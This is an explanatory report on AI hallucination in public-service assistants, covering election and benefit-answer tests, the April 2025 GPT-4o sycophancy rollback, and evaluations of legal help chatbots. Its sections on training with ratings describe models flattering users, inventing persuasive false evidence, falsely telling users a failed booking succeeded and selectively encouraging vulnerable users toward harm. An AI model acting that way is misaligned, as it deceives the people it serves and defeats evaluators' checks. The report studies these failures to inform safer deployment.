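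Which request a model received explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and which model received it explained 15%. The requests differed mainly in their task, which the operator of a public service cannot choose, so these figures do not show that rewording a prompt works twice as well as changing the model. The researchers also picked a very wide range of tasks, from misspelled packages, which models accepted as real 14% of the time, to invented JavaScript packages, which they accepted 94% of the time. A narrower range would have lowered the 34% figure.

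The wording of a request also affected how often models hallucinated. They did so on 64% of requests that began "For our internal docs, write a short example", but on only 43% to 44% of those presented as coming from a learner or as a quick question, a gap of 21 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 34). Each request appeared in only one of ten wordings, so some of the gap may exist because certain wordings were paired with harder requests, although the wordings ranked in the same order after adjusting for the type of task. Choosing a better model could still matter more, because the hallucination rates of the five largest models ranged from 23% to 53%.

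Framing may also explain an apparent conflict with HalluHard, in which models usually abstained when asked about invented artworks and papers. HalluHard asked about the items directly, whereas a request to write code with a package, or an official's request to draft a letter about form HG7, assumes that the item exists. The two studies also used mostly different models, so this explanation needs a test that presents the same false item both in a direct question and in a task.

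Reasoning again had mixed effects. MiniMax-M3, a reasoning model, had the lowest hallucination rate overall and fabricated on 31% of the impossible requests, which asked for nonexistent packages or features. But on 28 of 361 requests, including eight possible ones, it used its entire output limit on reasoning and never answered. Another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, far more than a non-reasoning model of the same size.

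Because even large models readily accept invented names, the researchers recommend checking each package against the official registry. A public service could check its form numbers and benefit names in the same way. In the code study, such a check could catch the 47% of hallucinations in which the code used something nonexistent. It would miss another 43%, in which the code would run but the comments or explanation made a false claim about it.

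### Answers that change from one day to the next

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks, whereas most tests ask each question once. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff assessed the repeated answers to 22 questions on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged factual accuracy, use of sources, whether the information was current, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance.

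Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. Most weaknesses were in details that affect people's rights. Models presented old figures or policies as current and applied rules from one part of the UK to all four nations, the same kind of error that CitizenQuery-UK found with the Scottish maternity grant. In a few cases, a model's answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

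A single test is misleading when an assistant's answers are inconsistent. An assistant that gets a question wrong on one day in ten has a 90% chance of passing if the tester asks once. If the tester asks daily for ten weeks and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing no error is below 0.1%. An operator should therefore test its most important questions repeatedly, including after launch, because a developer may update the model or the search results may change.

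Publishing correct information does not guarantee that chatbots will give better answers. In a separate analysis, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after the charity had written about the claims and content.

### Election questions in English and Spanish

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, tested six assistants' default models before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) is based on 2,400 answers collected in June, all with web search available. The assistants gave 1,800 of these answers to practical questions, such as how to vote by post, in ten states and two languages, and the other 600 to leading questions built around false or misleading claims.

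For the practical questions, the researchers first compiled full answers from official sources. A language model flagged possible errors, and seven analysts then classified each response.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Fall in Spanish, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | More than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 |
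| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | More than 20 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | More than 20 |

Overall, 71% of English answers and 55% of Spanish answers were accurate and complete. The failure rate is not a hallucination rate because it includes omissions. The share of answers that were outdated or wrong, about 12% in English and 18% in Spanish, is closer to a hallucination rate. Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November instead of 3 November.

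Nearly two thirds of the fall in Spanish came from incomplete or unclear answers. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, but they more often left out a deadline, an accepted form of identification or the option of a provisional ballot. A service that tests its assistant only in English would miss this problem, and counting only false statements would understate it.

Missing searches may be part of the cause. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of the Spanish ones were. De la Fuente and colleagues think the model probably did not search in these cases. They did not test the same questions with search forced on, so the uncited answers may also have come from harder questions. An operator can remove doubt about whether the assistant searched by making it search every time.

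Models also handled a rule better when the question was about that rule. Utah asks postal voters for four digits of identification, but officials can check the signature instead if the digits are missing. When the question was about the digits, 10 of 12 answers mentioned this fallback. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the fallback. Which? saw the same pattern in GOV.UK Chat's answers on rental income. People who don't know a rule exists can't ask about it, so tests need broad questions as well as precise ones.

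The leading questions gave much better results. The models refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in 1% and 2%. News organisations and fact-checkers have covered many of these claims in detail, and the models often cited these sources. On one less settled subject, the collection of other people's ballots in North Carolina, only Grok refuted the claim. A language model classified these answers, and analysts checked a 5% sample.

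CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that chatbots now avoid some obvious mistakes that earlier models made. But States United, a US democracy organisation, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI connected voters with authoritative election information less than half the time.

ISD asked each question once per model and language. It chose states where rules had recently changed or caused controversy, so its rates are probably worse than the national average. It tested five of the six models through developers' interfaces instead of the public apps, which may have extra safeguards. Newer models have since replaced some of those it tested.

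The differences between states suggest where a better model would help. In Ohio, the share of accurate and complete answers ranged from 30% for the weakest model to 83% for the strongest, so the information was available to a model that could find and use it. In Arizona, no model exceeded 70%, and every model except Gemini gave an outdated deadline for voters to confirm a disputed signature, five business days after the election instead of five calendar days. In November 2026, a voter relying on that answer could have gone to the county office on Tuesday, two days after the deadline.

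De la Fuente and colleagues attribute Arizona's results to a shortage of current, easy-to-find information. The evidence for this is modest, because each model gave only 30 answers per state and the signature question accounts for two of them. But the deadline is a clear case, with five models from different developers making the same mistake. Arizona's election officials can correct the pages that still give the old rule without waiting for any developer to act.

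## GPT-4o in April 2025: training on user ratings

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra training signal, which its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes as a likely contributing cause.

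### From a rating to a change in the model

OpenAI has not explained in detail how it used ratings in training. Meta has described a similar method, which used the heart emoji that people can add to a reply from its Meta AI chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in three steps.

1. Collecting ratings. Users gave a heart to only about one reply in 1,000. The researchers assembled a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%.
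2. Fitting a reward. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart. It can score any new reply without a user having to rate it.
3. Training the chatbot. The chatbot's model generated several replies to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring ones more likely. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

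The researchers then tried three weights for hearts and tested the resulting models on real users.

| Weight of hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Users often react to a friendly farewell with a heart, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes mid-conversation. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. It also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them. A public service would face the same problem when its assistant correctly tells someone they do not qualify for a benefit.

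### What changed in GPT-4o and what the tests missed

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

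Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an answer correcting the user's mistake scores 1 on the main signal and 0.2 on the ratings signal, while an answer agreeing with the mistake scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a 10% weight on ratings, the correction scores higher overall, at 0.92 to 0.63, but with a 50% weight the agreeing answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.60.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who rates an answer about a benefit straight away has not yet applied for the benefit and found out whether the answer was right. But OpenAI called its later explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports a test that removed only the ratings signal, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

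Before the release, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, as did its A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users. OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs ratings among other measures, so this one partly shared the bias of the new training signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users seemed to like the model. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination, but had used them more to track progress than to block a release.

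OpenAI first changed the system prompt to limit the damage, then restored the earlier version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, and block releases over problems such as hallucination or deception even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and neither account says that it would stop training on ratings. The change should help when users eventually discover an error, but someone who never learns that they missed out on a grant may stay satisfied.

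### Agreeing with a mistake and inventing a fact

A model can hallucinate by agreeing with a user's false claim as well as by inventing one itself. For example, if a fictional Home Heating Grant had a savings limit of £10,000, a model might give the right limit when someone simply asks for it. But if a citizen writes, "I have £8,000, so I'm over the limit, aren't I?", the same model might wrongly agree.

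*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) similarly limits sycophancy to agreement with a false belief the user has signalled, and excludes errors the model makes without such a signal. Other researchers use the word more broadly. Excessive praise for a poor job application is sycophantic in that wider sense, but may contain no false statement of fact.

The effect on the hallucination rate depends on how often users are mistaken. Suppose 10% of questions contain a false belief and the model endorses 20% of those beliefs, making 2% of all answers false. If training on ratings raises the share it endorses to 60%, false answers rise to 6% of the total. A test that uses only neutral questions would show no change.

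*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 by their risk of distorting the user's view of reality. When the risk was moderate or severe, the most common cause was that Claude validated what the user already believed, and outright fabrication was rare. Many of these conversations concerned other people's thoughts and motives, so the balance between validation and fabrication may differ for questions about tax or benefits.

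The researchers also found that, among conversations users had rated, those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Users chose whether to give a rating, so the sample may not be representative, but the result suggests that people can be pleased with an answer because they have not noticed that it misled them.

### How training magnifies a preference for agreement

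Shapira and colleagues use a standard formula for the effect of a reward on a model's answers:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken citizen 20% of the time and corrects her 80% of the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. The second row of the table starts from a model that hardly ever agrees.

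| Agreement before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The same reward does far more harm where the model was already unsure. An assistant trained this way would probably still correct a user's mistake about a well-known rule, but might start to agree with mistakes about an obscure one.

The researchers tested whether real reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. They used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On the rest, the corrections scored higher, and selecting answers by score then reduced sycophancy.

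Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT users do, because the rater may share the misconception. They did not test this. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 1 would keep agreement at 20%. The method requires software that reliably detects such endorsements, which is hard when a belief is only implied.

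### Wrong answers that convinced evaluators

The year before OpenAI's update, two experiments had pointed to the risks of training on approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is a proxy for people's judgement of an answer. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for the choice. The other was to write a short program.

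The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the story answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each story answer and ten minutes for each program, and they could read the story or run the program. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer.

| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Model of people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
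| Story questions | Model of general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 30% | 48% |

After training, the share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely changed. The trained model still invented evidence for wrong answers about the stories, and did so more persuasively. In one case it made up quotations containing economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

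A later re-examination, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the story experiment. It reports that the training software had cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

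The critics fixed these faults, switched to a newer model and reran the version with general chatbot preferences. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the newer model with the faults restored, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, so most of the gain came from access to the full story. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. The programming task had milder faults. The critics write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that they would be somewhat surprised if those faults explained most of the effect on that task.

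In a reply published with that post, the original researchers say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. This is a poor model of careful training with paid raters. It is closer to a citizen rating an answer about benefit rules without having read the official page, because the citizen and the reward model can both reward only what sounds right.

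### Simulated users who could be won over

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied ratings from users instead of hired evaluators. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users.

In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned it. After training, the assistant often told users the booking had succeeded. Ratings can therefore encourage fabrication as well as agreement if users cannot check a claim when they rate it.

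In another scenario, users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. The researchers made only 2% of these users respond well to encouragement. The model learned to encourage that 2% while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It identified the 2% from background details in the prompt. Some of these details described the users as gullible, but the effect remained when the researchers left such descriptions out.

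A test of average behaviour could easily miss a problem that affects one user in 50. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. A public service therefore has reason to test separately how its assistant treats users who seem confused, distressed or very trusting.

Two safeguards helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect on the harmful encouragement, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant began talking users out of booking.

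The experiment shows that a small minority of users whose ratings reward bad behaviour can be enough to change how a model treats that minority. It cannot show how common such ratings are among real people, because the researchers designed the simulated users to give them.

### What ratings can and cannot locate

Training on human preferences can also make models more truthful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that InstructGPT, an early model trained on the preferences of paid raters, made up information in 21% of answers that were meant to rely on a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The corrected story experiment also suggests this. *Who's in Charge?* used one of Anthropic's standard reward models to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 risky prompts. This neither reduced nor substantially increased the share of answers that could distort a user's beliefs or take over her decisions.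 The results seem to depend heavily on who gives the ratings and what they can check.

User ratings can point to answers that need checking, but they do not measure whether an answer is true. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, though the problem may be a rude tone or a slow reply.

Suppose users rate 1,000 answers, 100 of which are false. They notice 30 of the false answers and give them a thumbs-down. They also give a thumbs-down to 60 correct answers, perhaps because the answer was that they do not qualify.

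| | False answers | Correct answers | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| Thumbs-up | 70 | 840 | 8% |

An expert who reviews the thumbs-down answers will find errors more than three times as often as in a random sample. But most of the errors are among the answers that users liked, so the operator also needs to check a random sample of those. If a developer instead used the ratings as a reward, training would make 70 false answers more likely and 60 correct ones less likely. A reward based on checking answers against evidence, like those in the section on training models to abstain, avoids this problem to the extent that the evidence is complete.

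## Legal help assistants corrected by expert reviewers

Legal experts can find errors that users miss, but their time is limited. Three small AI legal assistants use that time in different ways.

| Assistant | Who asks the questions | Who checks the answers | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA, Alaska | People handling a dead relative's estate | Court staff, including attorneys | Mainly before release |
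| Beagle+, British Columbia | Anyone with an everyday legal problem | Lawyers at a non-profit | Before and after release |
| Caddy, England and Wales | Advisers at a charity | A supervisor | Before the adviser uses the answer |

### AVA: a three-month project that took more than a year

The Alaska Court System designed the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) to explain probate, the court process for transferring a dead person's property. LawDroid, a legal technology company, built AVA with a grant from the National Center for State Courts. The court system wanted AVA to help people the way staff do on its family law helpline, where callers describe their situation and get free guidance.

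The team expected to finish AVA in three months but needed more than 15, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026). In February 2025, Runyon's *Chatbots for justice* described AVA as in its final testing phase. The court released it 11 months later.

AVA uses RAG to answer from the court's self-help pages, but it hallucinated with every model the team tried. When the team asked where to get legal help, one answer suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, although Alaska has no law school. The team also found faulty inferences and inconsistent answers.

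The team changed several parts of the assistant:

- Sources: staff put substantial work into turning the court's web pages into a knowledge base, and LawDroid's founder, Tom Martin, restricted AVA to the relevant probate material.
- Model: the team compared GPT-4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for accuracy and tone.
- Citations: the team told the model to cite its sources, which made answers easier to check.
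- Tone: early versions offered condolences, and the team removed them because test users were tired of hearing them.

To test AVA, the team wrote 91 questions that court users might ask. Team members asked AVA each one, recorded the answer and judged its accuracy and clarity, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. LawDroid then made changes, and the team tested AVA again. *AVA Test Questions* (Court Leader's Advantage, 2026) includes "Can I lease my fishing permit through the estate?", "Can you represent me?" and "My husband hits me."

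Reading and judging 91 answers took too long, so the team cut the list to 16 questions. These included questions that AVA had previously got wrong, complicated questions, and basic questions that people were likely to ask often. The Court Leader's Advantage copy of the short list has nothing on fishing permits, domestic violence or requests for AVA to act as the user's lawyer, so the short test could miss errors that return on those subjects.

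The model cost little to run. Martin said 20 queries cost about 11 cents under one setup, so all 91 questions would have cost about 50 cents. The main expense was the reviewers' time. In a second article, Runyon reports that such a project commonly takes about 30% of each team member's time at first. AVA's team included the court administrator, the chief technology officer, a webmaster and two or three attorneys.

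The court also lowered its goal. Stacey Marz, its administrative director, told NBC News that the team was no longer confident that a chatbot could match its human staff, because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. The version released in January 2026 explains probate procedures, identifies forms and links to the court pages each answer is based on, but it does not tell people what to do in their own case.

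The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* warns users to check AVA's answers against those pages. It gives no accuracy figure for the live service. The court keeps transcripts to improve AVA, and the page mentions that outside organisations might audit the answers and publish a report.

### One error through the correction cycle

The law school error shows how a correction cycle works and where it can fail.

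| Step | What a team does | The law school error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Flag | Marks an answer that looks wrong | AVA recommended a law school's alumni network |
| 2. Verify | Has an expert check the claim and write a correct answer | Alaska has no law school |
| 3. Find the cause | Compares the answer with the retrieved text and the instructions | The claim came from outside the knowledge base |
| 4. Correct | Changes the documents, search, prompt or model | Martin restricted AVA to the relevant probate material |
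| 5. Retest | Asks the failed question again, with the other test questions | The team ran several rounds of tests, but neither published list has this question |
| 6. Monitor | Reads answers to real users | The court keeps transcripts and may review them |

The third step determines whether the correction will work. If AVA found the law school through a web search, restricting its sources would remove the error. If the claim came from the model's training, the restriction might not help. It would then be better to add a page listing places to get legal help in Alaska, which would give the model the right answer.

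The fifth step checks whether the correction worked, by asking the failed question again in several wordings, and whether it caused new errors, by asking the other questions. For example, a stricter rule against outside information could make AVA decline questions it used to answer well. NBC News does not report whether AVA now answers the question about legal help correctly.

### Beagle+: seven versions and 42 questions

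People's Law School is a non-profit that explains the law to the public in British Columbia. It launched Beagle+, a chatbot that answers from its websites, in February 2024. Before the launch, three lawyers compared versions of the chatbot on the same 42 questions (People's Law School, *How to test a GenAI chatbot*, 2025).

The team chose difficult questions that real people had asked. Eight were high-risk questions that the websites answered well, 17 were questions that the websites did not answer, and five needed up-to-date knowledge of the law. The other 12 came from recent conversations with an older version of the chatbot. For each question, the team wrote an ideal response and listed the points it should include.

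The lawyers rated every answer separately for safety and value. An answer was safe if it was legally accurate on points that affected someone's rights or the steps they might take. Value covered helpfulness, tone and whether the language helped the user to act.

| Model and prompt | Safe | Unsafe or very unsafe | Very valuable | Not valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first prompt | 35 | 7 | 1 | 11 |
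| GPT-4, first prompt | 37 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5, second prompt | 35 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-4, second prompt | 41 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-4, second prompt, lower temperature | 39 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-4, third prompt | 40 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, third prompt | 41 | 1 | 25 | 3 |

The clearest comparison is between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when both used the second prompt, because only the model differed. GPT-4 gave one unsafe answer and GPT-3.5 gave seven. If the models were equally safe, a gap at least that large would appear by chance in roughly one test in 20.

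The effect of the second prompt is harder to judge. It added "Think step-by-step", and GPT-4's unsafe answers fell from five to one. But the team also replaced three whole web pages with five passages of about 200 words, so the improvement may have come from the retrieved text. With the same instruction and fewer passages than before, GPT-3.5 still gave seven unsafe answers.

The third prompt asked for links within the answer and for writing at a grade 8 reading level (about age 13). With GPT-4, the number of very valuable answers rose from one to 10 while safety hardly changed, so the two ratings measure different things. A team that looked only at safety might have stopped at the second prompt, because GPT-4 gave safe answers to 41 of the 42 questions, but the lawyers judged 10 of its answers not valuable.

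### How corrections reach Beagle+

By August 2025, lawyers had reviewed every conversation since the launch for accuracy and helpfulness, according to People's Law School's *Beagle+ is generating attention* (2025). These reviews can reveal problems that no test question covers, including errors that appear only after several messages.

The team can correct an error in the prompt or in the source text. Staff write the web pages, and volunteer lawyers check them. According to People's Law School's *Beagle+*, software regularly exports the pages to the database that Beagle+ searches. When staff correct a page, the new text therefore reaches the website's readers and, after the next export, the chatbot. Staff do not have to maintain a separate set of documents for the chatbot, which could become inconsistent with the website.

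Reading every conversation becomes impractical as use grows. Beagle+ handled more than 15,000 conversations in the almost two years to January 2026, according to Citizen Portal's *Legal-tech panel lays out practical testing methods for AI* (2026), a machine-written summary of a panel discussion. GOV.UK Chat received about 15,000 questions in seven weeks.

The summary reports that an LLM judge now scores Beagle+ conversations and flags some for people to review. Reviewers can confirm or overrule the judge, and the work takes about 0.4 of a full-time post.

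This saves time, but reviewers may never see the errors that the judge misses. If the judge misses four errors in 1,000 conversations, a random check of 100 unflagged conversations would probably find none. The team can better estimate the judge's detection rate by running it on older conversations that lawyers have already reviewed.

### What the 99% measures

Runyon reports that testing and refinement gave Beagle+ "a 99% accuracy rate in legal conversations". The figure cannot come from one run of the 42 questions, because one error would give 97.6% and no errors would give 100%. It more likely comes from the lawyers' review of real conversations, but Runyon does not state how many conversations they reviewed, over what period, or how they defined accuracy.

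If the lawyers used the same definition of "safe" as in the 42-question test, 99% of legal conversations had no serious legal error. Some of those conversations could still contain hallucinations, because the lawyers did not count a slightly wrong detail, such as the name of an agency, as unsafe. The definition also does not mention omissions, so an answer that leaves out a useful option might count as safe and lose marks only for value.

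People's Law School's *Beagle+ fetches access to justice* reports that 79% of users in 2024 said Beagle+ was helpful. Citizen Portal gives a later figure of 82% overall, and about 90% in roughly 1,000 interactions after a switch to GPT-4.1. These ratings measure helpfulness, not accuracy, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 99% accuracy figure.

If the 99% accuracy rate applied to all 15,000 conversations, about 150 would contain a legal error. Beagle+ now uses GPT-5.4, so its current rate may be different.

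### How many errors a small test can miss

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of a low error rate. If an assistant gets a share p of questions wrong, and the errors are independent, its chance of answering n questions without an error is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a true error rate of 3%, the chance of a perfect score on 100 questions is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. To find the highest error rate that a perfect score leaves plausible, statisticians often set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

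p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The answer is close to 3/n for all but very small tests, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

| Questions, all answered correctly | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 42 | 7% |
| 91 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If AVA answered all 16 questions on its short list correctly, it could still plausibly get as many as one in six real questions wrong. If it answered all 91 questions correctly, that limit would fall to about one in 31. Beagle+ gave one unsafe answer in 42 in its last published test, so its true rate of unsafe answers could plausibly be as high as about 11%.

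These limits assume that the test questions are a random sample of what users ask, but neither team chose its questions that way. Both included difficult questions, which could make the test harder than normal use. But both also reused the same questions while making changes, which has the opposite effect. If a developer adjusts the prompt until all 16 answers are right, the score may show only that the prompt suits those 16 questions.

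The team can avoid this problem by holding some questions back until the final test, but it must replace any that it uses to make a correction.

Another risk of publishing a test is that newer models will be trained on the answers. This may have happened with the 42 questions and ideal responses that People's Law School released in March 2025 to help other organisations. The panel's suggestions included keeping the main test set private, generating variants of the questions and sharing labelled examples only with trusted partners.

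A short list of questions can still show whether a known error has returned. The team can run AVA's 16 questions for this purpose whenever a developer retires a model. Estimating the live error rate requires a larger random sample of real conversations. If 1% of conversations contain an error, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none, while a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include at least one.

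### Caddy: a supervisor approves each answer

Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice on benefits, debt, housing and other problems, developed Caddy with the UK government's Incubator for AI (i.AI). Caddy does not answer the public directly. The first version came from the branch covering Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford. It ran on Claude in early 2025, according to SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025).

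Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the procedure used in the pilot:

1. An adviser types a question about a client's problem.
2. Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, then drafts an answer with links.
3. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any corrections or context, and approves or rejects it.
4. If the supervisor approves, the adviser receives the answer with the supervisor's notes.
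5. The adviser explains it to the client.

The supervisor and the adviser can therefore each catch a hallucination before it reaches the client. The adviser can also notice that an answer does not fit the client's circumstances, which the supervisor may not know in full. The arrangement also has a regulatory purpose, because the supervisor works under the organisation's accreditation for immigration advice and Caddy therefore does not count as giving the advice itself.

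i.AI and Citizens Advice tested Caddy in a randomised controlled trial, which compared advisers who had the tool with a control group. Supervisors passed on 80% of its answers without revision, according to *Caddy*, a project summary by DSIT, i.AI and the Citizens Advice branch. Advisers received an approved answer in about four minutes, a time that includes the supervisor's check.

Stanford Law School describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six offices and gives the earlier response time as 10 minutes. That would make the saving 60%, not the 50% stated in the same article. Sky News' *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025) instead reports the average length of a phone call, which fell from eight minutes to four.

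UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results came from more than 1,000 calls. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as the control group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. Both results rely on the advisers' own judgement, and an adviser can be confident in a wrong answer. Neither summary reports an independent check of the advice clients received.

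Because the trial had a control group, it is better evidence about time and confidence than a before-and-after comparison would be. But neither summary gives the number of advisers in each group. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) also describes general problems in i.AI's trials, such as products that change during a test and people in control groups who borrow a colleague's laptop to use the tool. Such borrowing would usually make a tool's benefit look smaller than it is.

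### Approval is not the same as accuracy

A Stanford Law School article treats the 80% approval rate as the share of correct answers. The true share could be lower or higher, because a supervisor may approve a wrong draft that reads well or revise a correct one to add context. The article links the other 20% to vague questions and to gaps in the two sources, especially on specialised benefit and debt cases, but the hallucination rate is unknown.

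An approval rate can also rise because supervisors become less careful. Suppose 20 of every 100 drafts contain an error and supervisors approve every correct draft.

| | Errors caught | Drafts approved | Wrong answers sent to advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful supervisors | 18 | 82 | 2 |
| Hurried supervisors | 10 | 90 | 10 |

The second service has the higher approval rate, but its advisers receive five times as many wrong answers. A second expert could reveal this difference by rechecking a random sample of approved answers without knowing the first supervisor's decision. Supervisors' written corrections also show whether Caddy's sources, its search or the adviser's question needs to change.

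Supervisors were already overloaded before Caddy, and some advisers in the pilot wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves. Stanford Law School reports that Citizens Advice was exploring this option for experienced advisers. Citizens Advice also planned a bank of vetted answers that advisers could use without another review. Someone would have to recheck the bank whenever the rules changed, since an answer approved in March may be wrong after benefit rates rise in April.

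*Building better frontline services*, a page on i.AI's tools, reports that Caddy has since spread to more than 40 offices, with over 70 more on a waiting list. It gives a 90% approval rating from advisers, but this measures users' opinions, so it does not show an improvement on the supervisors' 80%. The page also says Caddy sends answers for human checks "when needed", whereas in the pilot a supervisor checked every answer. The trial included that check, so its results do not show how many errors would reach clients without it.

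## Home Office asylum tools: checking AI summaries after rollout

The Home Office, the UK ministry that decides asylum claims, relies on its caseworkers to catch errors in the AI summaries it gives them. Caddy's pilot required a supervisor to approve each answer, but the Home Office gives caseworkers the summaries without that approval. When the department's experts checked 203 summaries of asylum interviews in 2026, 45 failed.

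Caseworkers have two tools. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses claimants' interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search is a chat assistant that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in the countries people have fled. All caseworkers have had Policy Search since July 2025 and Case Summarisation since April 2026.

Both tools use GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report published by Open Rights Group (ORG) in October 2026. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that no published government document names the model. ORG is a digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, but most of its evidence comes from the department itself, in ministers' answers and letters and in replies to freedom of information requests.

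Omissions matter a great deal in asylum casework. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion from March 2026, a caseworker must consider all the material facts in both the claimant's account and the country information. Suppose a claimant says that police searched her home and, after she fled, went to her brother's house to look for her. A summary that mentions only the search contains nothing false, but it omits the later visit, which may be the best evidence that she is still in danger.

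### What the pilots measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared caseworkers who had an AI tool with those who did not.

| | Summary tool | Search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May to June, September to October | October to December |
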